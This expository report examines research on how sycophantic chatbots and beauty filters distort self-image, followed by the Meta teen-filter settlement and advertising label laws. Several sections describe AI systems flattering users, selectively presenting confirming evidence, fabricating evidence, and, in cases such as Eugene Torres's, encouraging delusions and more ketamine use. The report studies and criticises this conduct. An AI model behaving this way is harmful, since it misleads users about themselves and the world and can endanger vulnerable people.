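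Writers also learn from praise, since one who hears only about faults may cut the best paragraph along with the worst. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026) describes Writor, a feedback tool based on the methods of university writing centres. To avoid flattery, its designers tied praise to specific features of the text and combined it with criticism. Their audit found Writor's praise more specific than praise from a generic prompt, but specificity was still the lowest-rated quality of Writor's feedback. These results don't show whether students wrote better with the tool.

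The argument seems especially strong for people writing in a second language. Frequent grammatical errors can hide sound reasoning from the writer as well as the reader. A comment such as "your second point is convincing" shows the writer what to build on and requires no change to the grade. If adults react as children do, Brummelman and colleagues' results suggest that plain praise like this is safer than lavish praise for people who doubt themselves.

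Unduly harsh grades could discourage the same people. A second-language student whom Nova Lite wrongly failed would have been better off with a more generous grader, and warmer comments would not have corrected the mark. Little is known about how anxious or second-language writers respond to AI praise. Naveed and Fain took their email tasks from practice materials for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, but they recruited their participants in the United States and didn't report results for second-language writers separately.

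## How chatbots change people's estimates of their own ability and character

A student who hears that her essay is excellent may also conclude that she is a good writer, and she may keep believing this after the essay is finished. Chatbots can affect people's beliefs about themselves even in conversations about something else. In the most direct experiments so far, people discussed politics with a chatbot and rated themselves on traits such as intelligence.

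### Higher self-ratings after agreeable conversations

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers randomly gave each person one of four versions:

- a sycophantic chatbot, with instructions to validate the person's views on gun control;
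- a disagreeable chatbot, with instructions to question those views;
- an unprompted chatbot, which discussed gun control without special instructions;
- a control chatbot, which talked about owning dogs and cats.

The second experiment (1,019 people) used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third (1,183 people) added Claude and Gemini. It also separated chatbots that offered facts about the topic from chatbots that only validated or disagreed.

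In a randomized experiment, talking to a sycophantic chatbot raised people's belief that they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. A short chat about gun control doesn't make people more intelligent, so the chatbot must have changed their ratings without changing their ability. Some people may have underrated themselves beforehand and moved closer to the truth, but only test scores could show how many.

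The size of the effect on self-ratings is unclear. The figures in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) are for political attitudes. The sycophantic chatbot made views 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while the disagreeable one made views 2.28 points less extreme. The change in self-ratings may have been just as small. The study was still a preprint in January 2026, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026).

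Unprompted GPT-4o did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to. The results for the sycophantic versions therefore show how a chatbot can affect people when it is instructed to flatter them. An ordinary chatbot could have a weaker effect on self-ratings.

In the third experiment, one-sided facts explained most of the change in attitudes, while validation explained why people enjoyed the conversation. Validation probably also raised the self-ratings, since users learn nothing about their own intelligence from a fact about immigration. This is only a guess, because people may also feel clever when the facts seem to support their views.

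People saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, though both had instructions to respond to the user's opinion in a fixed way. Users who judge chatbots this way will discount criticism more readily than praise. By contrast, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Cheng and colleagues' participants rated flattering and critical models as about equally objective.

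These conversations were too brief to show whether a higher opinion of oneself lasts. One of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* ran for three weeks. The paper reports that sycophantic AI gave users emotional support and boosted their esteem immediately, but the paper mainly concerns users' relationships with other people.

### Overestimation without praise

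People can also overrate their performance when a chatbot pays them no compliments. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people in the United States 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, at least once on each problem. These are the average scores and estimates:

| | Problems correct, out of 20 |
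|---|---|
| Participants' actual score with ChatGPT | 12.98 |
| Their estimate of that score | 16.50 |
| ChatGPT's score on its own | 13.65 |
| Participants' estimate of ChatGPT's score on its own | 17.74 |
| Their estimate of their own score without ChatGPT, before the task | 11.64 |
| The same estimate, after the task | 11.61 |

Participants who used ChatGPT to help with logic problems overestimated their scores by about 3.5 points. The task did not require ChatGPT to describe or grade them.

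*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) explains how this can happen. When people work alone, the quality of their output usually reflects their competence. With AI, a novice can produce work that looks like an expert's, so they can no longer use its quality to judge their own skill. People working alone also notice when they are struggling, whereas ChatGPT gives a fluent explanation whether or not it is right. Fernandes and colleagues' participants were almost as confident in their wrong answers (77 out of 100) as in their right ones (82).

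Much of the error seems to come from participants overrating ChatGPT rather than themselves. They thought it would solve nearly 18 of the 20 problems alone, about four too many. (The answers vary so widely that some participants must have entered impossible numbers above 20, but the highest scorers, whose answers varied little, also estimated about 18.) Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question and often accepted its answer. Someone who copies answers from a tool they expect to score 18 has good reason to expect a high score.

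Using ChatGPT left people's estimates of their unaided ability almost unchanged. Those estimates were probably already too high, since an earlier sample of 3,543 people averaged 9.45 on the same problems without AI. The study is good evidence that people misjudge the work they do with AI, but it doesn't show that AI makes them think they are cleverer.

*Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes a second study, with 452 people, that included a group without AI and offered a bonus to anyone who estimated their score correctly. The overestimation recurred despite the bonus, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

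In the first study, only one of the three measures of AI literacy, technical understanding, had a significant correlation with overestimation, and the correlation was just 0.21. One of the researchers, Robin Welsch, overstated this evidence in telling Aalto University that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". People who trust AI may also be more inclined to learn about it.

Whether users overestimate or underestimate their performance depends on how good the tool is. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o and would probably solve more of these problems, so an estimate of 16.5 could be too low. Users might still misjudge what they could do alone.

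In *Designing Against Deskilling* (September 2026), 704 people in five groups, one without AI, predicted their scores on a six-question test. On average, they underestimated themselves, by 0.93 points in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with ordinary AI help. The five groups did not differ significantly. The 0.4-point gap between those two groups could reflect a small effect of AI on people's confidence, but it could easily be chance.

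### Why chatbot personality readings feel accurate

People also ask chatbots to describe them. Many find the descriptions strikingly accurate, but a 1949 experiment shows why that impression is unreliable.

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer argued that a personality description can be true of someone and still be worthless, because it is true of everyone. He compared it to having two eyes, which all vertebrates have and which therefore doesn't distinguish one from another.

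Forer gave a personality test to his introductory psychology class, which had 39 students according to Colby College. A week later, he gave every student the same personality sketch. He had taken most of its statements from a newsstand astrology book. Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment*, report that the students rated its accuracy at 4.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 5. No one gave it less than 2, and only five gave it less than 4.

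The tendency to accept vague, general descriptions as personal ones is called the Forer effect or the Barnum effect. A chatbot can easily produce it with a line that fits almost anyone, such as this invented example, "You enjoy company, but sometimes you need time to yourself." The chatbot can also mix such lines with real details from earlier chats, which may make the vague parts more convincing.

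In an experiment in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), people received fictitious predictions from an AI. They judged the positive ones more valid, personalised, reliable and useful than the negative ones, though they had no more reason to think them accurate.

Chinese social media has many posts about asking chatbots to tell fortunes. In *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026), 61% of posts were positive, often praising the accuracy of the predictions. About 6% were negative, and some of those complained that the chatbot told users what they wanted to hear.

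*Divination by Prompt* (2026) attributes much of this apparent accuracy to the Forer effect and selective memory. A user may remember a guess that seemed to fit a childhood change of school and forget the wrong ones. People are also more likely to post about a reading that impressed them, so the share of positive posts is a poor guide to how often the readings are right.

A validated questionnaire is a better check. In the comparison described in the first section, chatbot and questionnaire scores agreed only moderately, though participants rated the accuracy of both at about 4 out of 5. Forer's students gave a similar rating to a personality sketch from an astrology book, so such a rating can't show that the chatbot has learned anything about the user.

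Researchers can also test whether a description of a person predicts something it wasn't based on. In *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025), a model receives a person's answers to 20 personality questions and predicts their answers to other questionnaires. A description that fits everyone would fail this test because it would predict the same answers for each person. The model in this study starts from structured answers, but people usually ask a chatbot to describe them based on months of ordinary chat. There seems to be little research comparing those descriptions with validated measures.

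Researchers could fill part of the gap by showing people their own reading and a stranger's, without labels, and asking which one is theirs. If people chose correctly only half the time, the readings would contain no recognisable personal information. The readings could still be accurate in Forer's sense, by fitting everyone.

### What a compliment is worth as evidence

The same reasoning applies to praise, which is informative only if good work receives it more often than bad work does. Suppose an honest reader praises strong work 80% of the time and weak work 40% of the time. Each compliment then doubles the odds that the work is strong:

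new odds = old odds × (0.80 ÷ 0.40)

A writer who thinks there is a 50% chance that her work is strong starts with odds of 1 to 1. If each compliment from an honest reader doubles those odds, five compliments raise them to 32 to 1, or about 97%. Compliments from a flatterer who praises everything should leave her estimate at 50%. If she mistakes the flatterer for an honest reader, she will reach 97% even though her arithmetic is correct.

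A flatterer may also be slightly selective. The middle column below is for one who praises all strong work and 90% of weak work:

| Compliments | Honest reader | Selective flatterer | Praises everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 53% | 50% |
| 3 | 89% | 58% | 50% |
| 5 | 97% | 63% | 50% |

Real chatbots probably fall between the first and last columns. The models that Vennemeyer and colleagues tested praised better contributions more, but the difference was too small.

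The calculation also assumes that each compliment is independent evidence. Five compliments on one essay from one chatbot are much weaker evidence than compliments from five independent readers, because whatever led the chatbot to give the first probably led it to give the others.

A suspicious writer would judge her work more accurately. Suppose she starts out thinking that the chatbot is equally likely to be an honest reader or to praise everything. After five compliments, she should think there is an 86% chance that the chatbot praises everything, and only a 57% chance that her work is strong. An honest reader would seldom praise even strong work five times in a row, so unbroken praise is mostly evidence that the chatbot praises everything.

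Rathje and colleagues found that many people regarded sycophantic chatbots as unbiased. This suggests that many users treat a chatbot's compliments as if they came from an honest reader, without allowing for flattery.

### When a chatbot picks agreeable examples

A chatbot can also mislead people through the examples it chooses. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) tested this with a game in which 557 people tried to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers.

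Participants first saw the numbers 2, 4, 6. They guessed the rule behind them and rated how likely they were to be right, from 0 to 100. The chatbot, running GPT-5.1, then showed another set that fit the rule, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" and then saw 8, 10, 12 would feel confirmed, although the guess was too narrow. Seeing 2, 8, 14 would have shown them their mistake.

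The researchers randomly assigned people to five versions of the chatbot. These are the main results:

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| No instruction, but told to praise the person's thinking | 11.8% | not given |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
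| Ordinary GPT-5.1, no instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot became slightly more confident, though 94% of them had the wrong rule. Those who saw random examples found the correct rule five times as often. Their confidence fell sharply, which was reasonable for the majority who were still wrong.

The confidence results are stronger than some of the discovery results. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting examples could be due to chance (p = 0.14), and the comparison between the ordinary chatbot and random examples was exploratory. But confidence ratings were missing for 16% of people in the random group, compared with 2% in the confirming group. If the people who left were unusually confident or unsure, their absence would distort the comparison of confidence between these groups.

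The chatbot that praised people's thinking did no worse than the ordinary one. The choice of examples therefore seems to have mattered more than compliments, which fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts changed attitudes more than validation did. A chatbot that stopped complimenting users could still mislead them by choosing evidence that agrees with them.

Batista and Griffiths also show mathematically why such examples teach people nothing. Take the writer again, and suppose she is now 60% sure that her work is strong. She voices that opinion 60% of the time and the opposite opinion 40% of the time. The chatbot replies as an honest reader would if whatever she had just said were true. The chance that it praises her is:

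0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64

If she takes the reply as honest, praise raises her belief to 75% and criticism lowers it to 33%. Her average belief afterwards is 0.64 × 75% + 0.36 × 33%, or 60%, the same as before. This holds whether the work is good or bad, because the replies depend only on what she said. But if she keeps voicing the same opinion, the replies will make her increasingly sure of it.

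The result assumes that the chatbot picks examples to fit the user's stated belief, and that the user thinks those examples are a fair sample of the world. It doesn't require vanity or wishful thinking. The experiment supports the first assumption for a number game that took most people about five minutes, with nothing at stake. People may hold beliefs about their own talents more firmly than beliefs about a game, and they have other evidence about their talents.

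### How even an ideal reasoner can be misled

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, use a computer simulation to study longer conversations. The simulated user updates her beliefs perfectly by the rules of probability. She is unsure about one yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and each round of the conversation has four steps:

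1. The user states an opinion, choosing each side as often as she currently believes it.
2. The chatbot privately collects two pieces of evidence. Each points to the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. With probability π, the chatbot gives the reply that best supports her stated opinion, even if it has to invent the evidence. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random.
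4. The user updates her belief as if the chatbot were always impartial.

In the simulation, a catastrophic spiral means that the user becomes at least 99% sure of the false answer within 100 rounds. Each piece of evidence shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5, so the user has to hear 12 more misleading pieces than correct ones. With an impartial chatbot, this should happen by bad luck in fewer than 1% of conversations. The rate rises with π, the probability that the chatbot flatters, and reaches 50% when it always does. Even at π = 0.1, the rate is significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot.

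Chandra and colleagues then tested two remedies. The first was to forbid the chatbot from inventing evidence. Spirals became less common but still increased with sycophancy, because the chatbot could still choose whichever true fact suited the user. The reply in the first section that lists only an essay's real strengths works the same way.

The second remedy was to tell the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. She then estimated π as well as the answer, and spirals became much rarer. But they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values, the flattery was so obvious that she learned to ignore it. With both remedies together, sycophancy still raised the rate of spirals when π was 0.2 or higher. The informed user was more vulnerable to selected truths than to invented evidence, probably because selection is harder to detect.

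Chandra and colleagues say that their ideal user sets an upper limit on how well real people can resist. That is true only if real people face the same situation. Real people reason less well than the simulated user, but many have better evidence. She has no source except the chatbot, and she can't stop the conversation, ask a friend or sit an exam. Chandra and colleagues also start her at 50% belief in the truth, and they note that a stronger initial belief makes spirals rarer.

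Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reports more encouraging results from an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision. On average, AI advice moved people away from their initial leanings, even though the model used flattering language and favoured considerations that supported those leanings. Most experts surveyed for the study had predicted the opposite. Greater sycophancy made the advice less beneficial, but the advice was usually informative enough to outweigh that effect.

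This fits the simulation, in which a mildly sycophantic chatbot still helps most users find the truth. That result is less reassuring about self-image. A chatbot often has more information about economics than the user does, but it gets most of its information about the user's character from the user, so it has less independent information for correcting a mistaken self-view.

### Grandiose delusions

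A grandiose delusion is a fixed false belief that one has exceptional powers, importance or insight. Allan Brooks, discussed in the first section, is the best-known example of someone developing such a belief in conversations with a chatbot. Chandra and colleagues also describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks, he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine on the chatbot's advice and cut ties with his family.

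According to their chat transcripts, both men eventually suspected that the chatbot was flattering them but continued to spiral. Similarly, the informed user in the simulation can know about sycophancy and still be misled. But two cases can't show how often a warning fails, because people who took their suspicions seriously and stopped would rarely make the news.

The Human Line Project, which collects such cases, had documented almost 300 when Chandra and colleagues wrote their paper in early 2026. News reports had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths and five wrongful-death lawsuits. These numbers are tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots, but they can't be used to calculate a rate, because many cases probably go unreported and some reported ones may have had other causes.

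Many chatbot users would develop psychosis even if chatbots had no effect. If, for illustration, one person in 10,000 has a first episode in a given year, that would be 100,000 people among a billion users. Many of them would discuss their delusions with a chatbot, as they might with a friend.

An inflated self-image can also lead to heavy chatbot use. Mania can make people sleepless, talkative and convinced of their own genius, and someone in that state may talk to a chatbot all night. Drugs can contribute too, as ketamine may have for Torres. Chat logs can show whether the user or the chatbot first raised a grandiose idea and whether the chatbot encouraged it, but not what would have happened without the chatbot.

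Researchers can't ethically try to induce delusions in an experiment, so better evidence would have to come from comparing similar people. For example, they could compare the records of people who had a first episode of delusions with those of similar people who didn't, and check whether heavy chatbot use began before the earliest symptoms. The experiments on ordinary users are a poor substitute, because gaining five points of confidence in a number game is very different from losing touch with reality. The simulation shows only that sycophancy could contribute to that.

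## Legal limits and warning labels for beauty filters

Lawmakers and regulators have dealt with flattering pictures mainly by limiting which filters teenagers can use and by making advertisers label retouched photos. The most prominent American limit on filters comes from a lawsuit against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

### The Meta consent judgment

A large group of US states sued Meta in 2023. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), they alleged that Meta built features that drove compulsive use by children and lied about the risks. The trial began on 18 August 2026, and the two sides settled eight days later. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered a consent judgment the same day, which made the settlement an enforceable court order. The legal newspaper Daily Journal reports that she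 worried about ways around the parental controls but would not prolong the case "for a tweak".

Meta denied the allegations, and the case ended without a final ruling on them. Earlier, a federal judge had rejected Meta's attempt to win without a trial. NPR's *When a teen posts a selfie, how much filter is 'too much'* (2026) mentions the judge's statement in that ruling that harmful filters kept getting past Meta's safeguards. At that stage, a judge interprets the evidence in favour of the side that wants the trial, so the remark does not establish that filters harmed anyone.

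Most of the judgment concerns other features, such as a default two-hour daily limit and hidden like counts. One clause requires Meta to disable "cosmetic procedure filters" for teen users, meaning people whose stated or predicted age is 13 to 17. EconoTimes' *Settling States Face Deadline to Define Meta’s Teen Cosmetic-Filter Rules* (2026) summarises the definition. A filter has to distort, sculpt, redefine or idealise the user's face, and the result has to be one that would require cosmetic surgery or extreme make-up. The definition excludes:

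- fantasy, character and animal effects;
- parody and extreme distortions;
- make-up-style edits and skin smoothing, if they leave the structure of the face unchanged and don't meaningfully alter skin tone.

The agreement took effect on 27 August 2026, but the filter rule starts on 27 February 2027. It applies in 47 states, Washington DC and three territories. Texas made a separate agreement, according to *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Florida and New Mexico are missing from Meta's list of participants. Under its own terms, the judgment sets no standard or precedent for other states or countries.

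### Applying the definition

Here is how the definition seems to apply to five common cases:

| Effect | Likely result for a teen user | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Skin smoothing | Allowed | How much change in skin tone is "meaningful" |
| Narrowed nose | Blocked | Whether shading that only makes the nose look narrower counts |
| Puppy face | Allowed | Whether the filter may also slim the face underneath |
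| Modest change of eye shape | Unclear | Whether ordinary make-up could produce the same look |
| Portrait made by an image generator | Unclear | Whether an image generator is a "filter" at all |

Nose narrowing is the easiest filter effect to block, because narrowing a real nose takes surgery. But make-up artists can make a nose look narrower by darkening its sides. A filter that copied this shading would leave the structure of the face unchanged, so it might be exempt even if the selfie looked much the same as one with a digitally narrowed nose.

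Edits to eye shape are harder to classify because eyeliner can make eyes look larger or more slanted, while eyelid surgery can change their actual shape. A small digital change could pass for either, and the agreement gives no examples of such borderline edits.

The judgment binds Meta, so it doesn't stop a teenager from generating a portrait in another company's app and posting it on Instagram. If Meta made the tool, a state could argue that a portrait with a new jaw "idealises" the user's face. Meta could answer that the tool draws a new picture rather than filtering an existing one. Meta's argument would be weaker for an editor that starts from the user's selfie, since the user sees the same kind of result as with a filter.

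The states had to send Meta a letter by 27 October 2026 with examples of effects that do and don't meet the definition. NPR reported two days before the deadline that the states were still deciding which effects met it. It isn't clear whether they sent the letter on time or which examples they chose, so the eye-shape and portrait cases remain unresolved.

The definition also seems to leave out some of the effects with the best evidence of harm. It concerns the user's face, so a filter that slims only the body appears to fall outside the rule. Yet Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz's experiment, described earlier, found harm from a slimming filter and measured worries about weight and body size. This gap may matter more in future, since Florencia Solari, a technologist who designs such effects, told NPR that fashion is now moving "towards extreme thinness".

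Another gap is that the rule targets the most drastic changes, so it will tend to miss the subtle edits that people are most likely to mistake for a real face. Mia Lerner, a 17-year-old campaigner on body image who says beauty filters contributed to her eating disorder, welcomed the rule. But she told NPR that she finds it easy to dismiss an obviously artificial picture and much harder not to compare herself with a slightly edited one. The experiments on spotting retouched faces give some support to her worry, since participants were barely more suspicious of smoothed skin than of an unedited photo.

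### What Meta had already banned

In October 2019, Meta, then called Facebook, said it would remove Instagram effects associated with cosmetic surgery. Some of these drew a surgeon's marker lines on the user's face.

The states alleged that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later rejected a broader ban on filters that simulate surgery. According to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg opposed banning plastic surgery filters* (2023), their complaint says he received internal memos in 2020 describing Meta's consultation with independent experts about body dysmorphia and eating disorders. It says that in early April he cancelled a meeting on the subject and vetoed the proposed ban, and that he dismissed concerns about the filters as "paternalistic". No court decided whether this account is accurate.

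Meta replied that it bans filters that "directly promote" cosmetic surgery, changes in skin colour or extreme weight loss. The reply and the allegation can both be true. A company can ban filters that promote surgery by drawing marker lines on the face, but keep those that simulate the result, such as a smaller nose, without mentioning an operation. The second kind is probably far more popular.

When it announced the settlement, Meta (2026) said it already blocked teenagers from using cosmetic surgery filters and would now block extreme make-up filters too. But the California Attorney General listed the ban on plastic surgery filters among the "massive transformations" that the states had won. Both descriptions could be correct if Meta had been defining these filters more narrowly than the judgment does, but Meta's statement doesn't define them.

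Even if the rule mostly repeats an existing policy, the judgment makes that policy harder to abandon. Meta could have changed its own policy at any time, but the new restrictions are legally binding, as JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) points out. Most of the terms last ten years. An independent auditor will test Meta's compliance annually for the first five years and report to the states.

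### Limits on other platforms

TikTok announced in November 2024 that it would restrict some appearance effects for users under 18. The Guardian reported at the time that the restrictions would cover effects that enlarge the eyes, plump the lips or smooth the skin, but not comic ones such as dog noses. If TikTok still applies them in that form, its policy is stricter than the Meta judgment, which allows skin smoothing. The policy is also easier to reverse, because TikTok adopted it voluntarily.

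NPR confirmed in October 2026 that TikTok restricts under-18s from using beauty filters and reported that Snapchat does not. YouTube told NPR that it has no filters. On all these platforms, people can still post pictures altered in another app. That extra step may deter a teenager who is only playing with the camera, but it will hardly stop one who is already preoccupied with the size of their nose.

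### Free expression, age checks and vagueness

Supporters of the filter rule argue that it removes a source of unhealthy comparison. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement with Meta* gives the reason as "limiting exposure to unrealistic and potentially harmful beauty standards". The Colorado Attorney General's *Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta* links beauty filters and visible like counts to poor mental health in children and teenagers.

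The surveys support the word "linked", but they don't establish that filters cause the problem. The studies described in earlier sections also recruited mostly adults, so states are extending their results to younger people. That may be reasonable, since teenagers could be more sensitive to comparison than adults, but the size of any benefit is a guess. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, a commentary from the same think tank, AEI, is more sceptical and describes these features as ones that "ostensibly harm some teens' sense of their self-worth".

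The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects to the whole settlement, arguing that it will make young users less able to speak, find information and art, form communities and play (EFF, 2026). This objection applies more strongly to the time limits than to the filter rule, which still lets teenagers post any pictures they like, including altered ones. But choosing how one's face looks in a picture is also a form of expression. Because Meta agreed to the rule, no court had to decide whether a state could impose it by law without violating the right to free speech.

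EFF's privacy objection is harder to answer. A rule for people aged 13 to 17 works only if Meta knows which users are in that age group, and EFF warns that age checks mean collecting more personal data from users of every age, which would expose them to data breaches and government requests. Techdirt's *Meta’s $17 Billion Settlement Is A Bad Deal For Teens* (2026) makes the same objection to age gates. However, the filter rule adds little to the privacy risk, because the time limits and overnight blocks need age checks anyway. Banning surgery-like filters for everyone would require no age checks, but adults who enjoy the filters would lose them too.

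The complaint about vagueness is partly right. "Extreme" and "idealise" depend on taste, and so does the point at which a small change in the eyes becomes one that only surgery could produce. But Solari overstated the problem in telling NPR that states wanting to define a beauty filter would have to define beauty itself. The test is whether a look would require surgery or extreme make-up, and a surgeon can often judge that without a theory of beauty.

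David Greene, a senior lawyer at EFF, asked what would happen if one state accepted a filter that lifts the eyebrows and another did not. A detailed letter would reduce this problem but not remove it, because filter designers can keep inventing effects that its examples don't cover.

Other critics think the rule has the wrong target. Kelly Frasier, a co-author of a recent study on social media and adolescents' body image, told NPR that filters will probably be obsolete within a few years, and that legislators should focus on AI and minors more broadly. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) argues that Meta sells young people's attention to advertisers, and that the settlement leaves this business in place. The second argument applies to filters too. If an app promotes whichever filters people use most, banning the most drastic ones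 will shift users to the most flattering ones that remain.

It will be difficult to find out whether the rule helps. Researchers could compare teenagers in participating states with those in Florida and New Mexico, before and after February 2027. But PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) describes a single six-month deadline for the product changes, so if teenagers in participating states became happier with their looks, the cause could just as well be the daily limit or the hidden like counts. A better test would start the filter rule earlier in some randomly chosen places than in others. The settlement sets up a research foundation that will receive data from consenting users. Those data could at least show whether teenagers moved to filters in other apps.

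### Laws on retouched advertisements

Norway and France have relied on labels. Since 1 July 2022, Norway has required advertisers to add a standard label to any picture in which they have altered the shape, size or skin of a person's body. The label must cover about 7% of the picture. The rule also applies to influencers' paid promotions and covers changes made with a filter, so a paid post showing lips enlarged by a filter needs the label.

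France's first rule, in force since October 2017, was narrower. It requires advertisers to print "Photographie retouchée" ("retouched photograph") on commercial pictures in which they have made a model's figure thinner or thicker. The maximum fine is €37,500, or 30% of the cost of the advertisement if that is higher. The rule doesn't cover retouched skin or hair.

A French law of June 2023 went further for influencers by requiring a label on promotional images with an altered figure or face, and a separate label, "Images virtuelles" ("virtual images"), on faces or figures produced by AI. The European Commission objected that parts of the law conflicted with EU rules, and France revised it by ordinance in November 2024. The 2023 wording may therefore no longer describe what influencers must do.

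These laws protect people who look at advertisements. They don't apply to someone who slims her jaw in a private selfie, or to the app she uses. They could affect her only indirectly, by making the pictures she compares herself with more honest.

### Whether labels reduce body dissatisfaction

In the typical experiment, women look at pictures of slim models, with or without a label, and then rate their satisfaction with their own bodies. One of the first studies, *Reality Check* (2012), had an encouraging result. Amy Slater, Marika Tiggemann and colleagues showed magazine fashion spreads to 102 female students. Those whose pictures carried a warning about digital alteration were less dissatisfied with their bodies afterwards than those who saw the same pictures without one.

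Later experiments mostly failed to repeat this. In a 2013 study, Tiggemann, Slater and colleagues found that labels on fashion advertisements made no overall difference to body dissatisfaction. Labels that named the altered body part seemed to increase it among women who often compared their looks with other people's. In an eye-tracking study from the same group, such labels drew women's gaze to the body parts they named, which may explain the effect.

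Labels on social media pictures have done no better. Jasmine Fardouly and Elise Holland (2018), in *Social Media Is Not Real Life*, showed young women idealised pictures of another woman from Instagram, some with a disclaimer. The disclaimers didn't improve the viewers' mood or body image, but they led viewers to think less well of the woman in the pictures, which gives ordinary users a reason not to label their own pictures.

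*Labels to Prevent the Detrimental Effects of Media on Body Image* (Danthinne, Giorgianni and Rodgers, 2020) pooled experiments on labels and found no overall benefit for body dissatisfaction. A systematic review by Sarah McComb and Jennifer Mills in the same year reached a similar conclusion. Together they are fairly strong evidence that a short label does little for a young woman who has just seen an idealised picture. The Chinese panel study likewise did not find that knowing about editing reliably protects women. People may compare themselves with a picture before they think about whether it is real, or they may still want to look like it when they know it is false.

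The experiments are weaker evidence about the laws themselves. A law might embarrass advertisers into retouching less, so people would see fewer altered bodies and few labels. Laboratory studies can't detect that effect because the researchers choose the pictures. Researchers could test for it by comparing advertisements from before and after a law took effect, ideally alongside advertisements from a similar country without one. Labels also have a purpose apart from body image, since people buying skin cream benefit from knowing that software smoothed the model's skin.

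Nearly all these experiments used pictures of other people, so they provide little evidence about labels on one's own filtered face. Such labels may have even less effect, because someone who has just switched on a filter already knows the image is altered, while a magazine reader may not know that a photo has been retouched. The participants in Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz's experiment applied the slimming filter themselves, and it still affected them. A label stating only that a filter was on would have given them no new information. A label showing how much the filter had changed their face would at least give users new information, and companies could add one without waiting for a law.

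## Designing and testing tools that portray users accurately

Developers could make their tools more accurate without waiting for regulators. In the table, "tested" means researchers have tried the change, or something close to it, in an experiment, and "inferred" means the evidence for the change comes from related findings.

| Tool | Change | Measurable target | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Leave the face alone unless the user asks | Facial proportions stay within normal variation between photos | Inferred |
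| Image | Build avatars from the user's real measurements | Users judge their own body accurately | Partly tested |
| Image | Show the original beside the edit | Users know what changed and don't like their face less | Inferred |
| Writing | Hide the author from the grader | Same grade with and without "I wrote this" | Problem tested, remedy inferred |
| Writing | Give the grader a fixed rubric and a sample text at each grade | Grades match a panel's in average and spread | Rubric tested, samples inferred |
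| Writing | Fix the grade, then word the criticism kindly | Readers can guess the grade from the comments | Partly tested |
| Self-assessment | Have users predict a score, then take a test | Predictions get closer to scores | Tested on quizzes, inferred for chatbots |

### Image tools

If a woman asks an image editor to add a dog to her photo, her face should keep its proportions. Suppose her nose is 36 pixels wide and the outer corners of her eyes are 90 pixels apart, a ratio of 0.40. If her nose is 33 pixels wide after the edit and her eyes haven't moved, the ratio is 0.37, and the editor has narrowed her nose by about 8%. The ratio is a better measure than the width alone because the editor may also have resized the picture. Turning the head changes the ratio too, so the developer should first photograph the same people several times to see how much the ratio varies without editing.

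The developer should also measure likeness with a face-recognition model, but this alone would miss most flattery, because beauty filters barely affected face recognition in Riccio and colleagues' tests. Strangers' ratings of both versions would show whether the face became more attractive. The test must also check that the dog appeared.

The surest way to keep an edit from changing a face is to paste the original pixels back afterward. Written instructions are less reliable, since the image editors Ilyosbekov tested kept smoothing skin after he told them not to. Pasting doesn't work when the user wants new lighting or a new pose, as in a studio headshot. For those requests, the software could generate several portraits and discard any whose facial proportions have changed too much. The idea that users would feel better about their faces as a result is an inference.

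Designers can build an avatar from the user's own measurements, so that it becomes slimmer only if the user moves a slider. Fiedler and colleagues found that people judged the weight of a lifelike copy of themselves more accurately than that of a generic figure. This supports realistic avatars on grounds of accuracy, but it doesn't show that they make people happier, and the evidence that idealising portrayals do harm is mixed.

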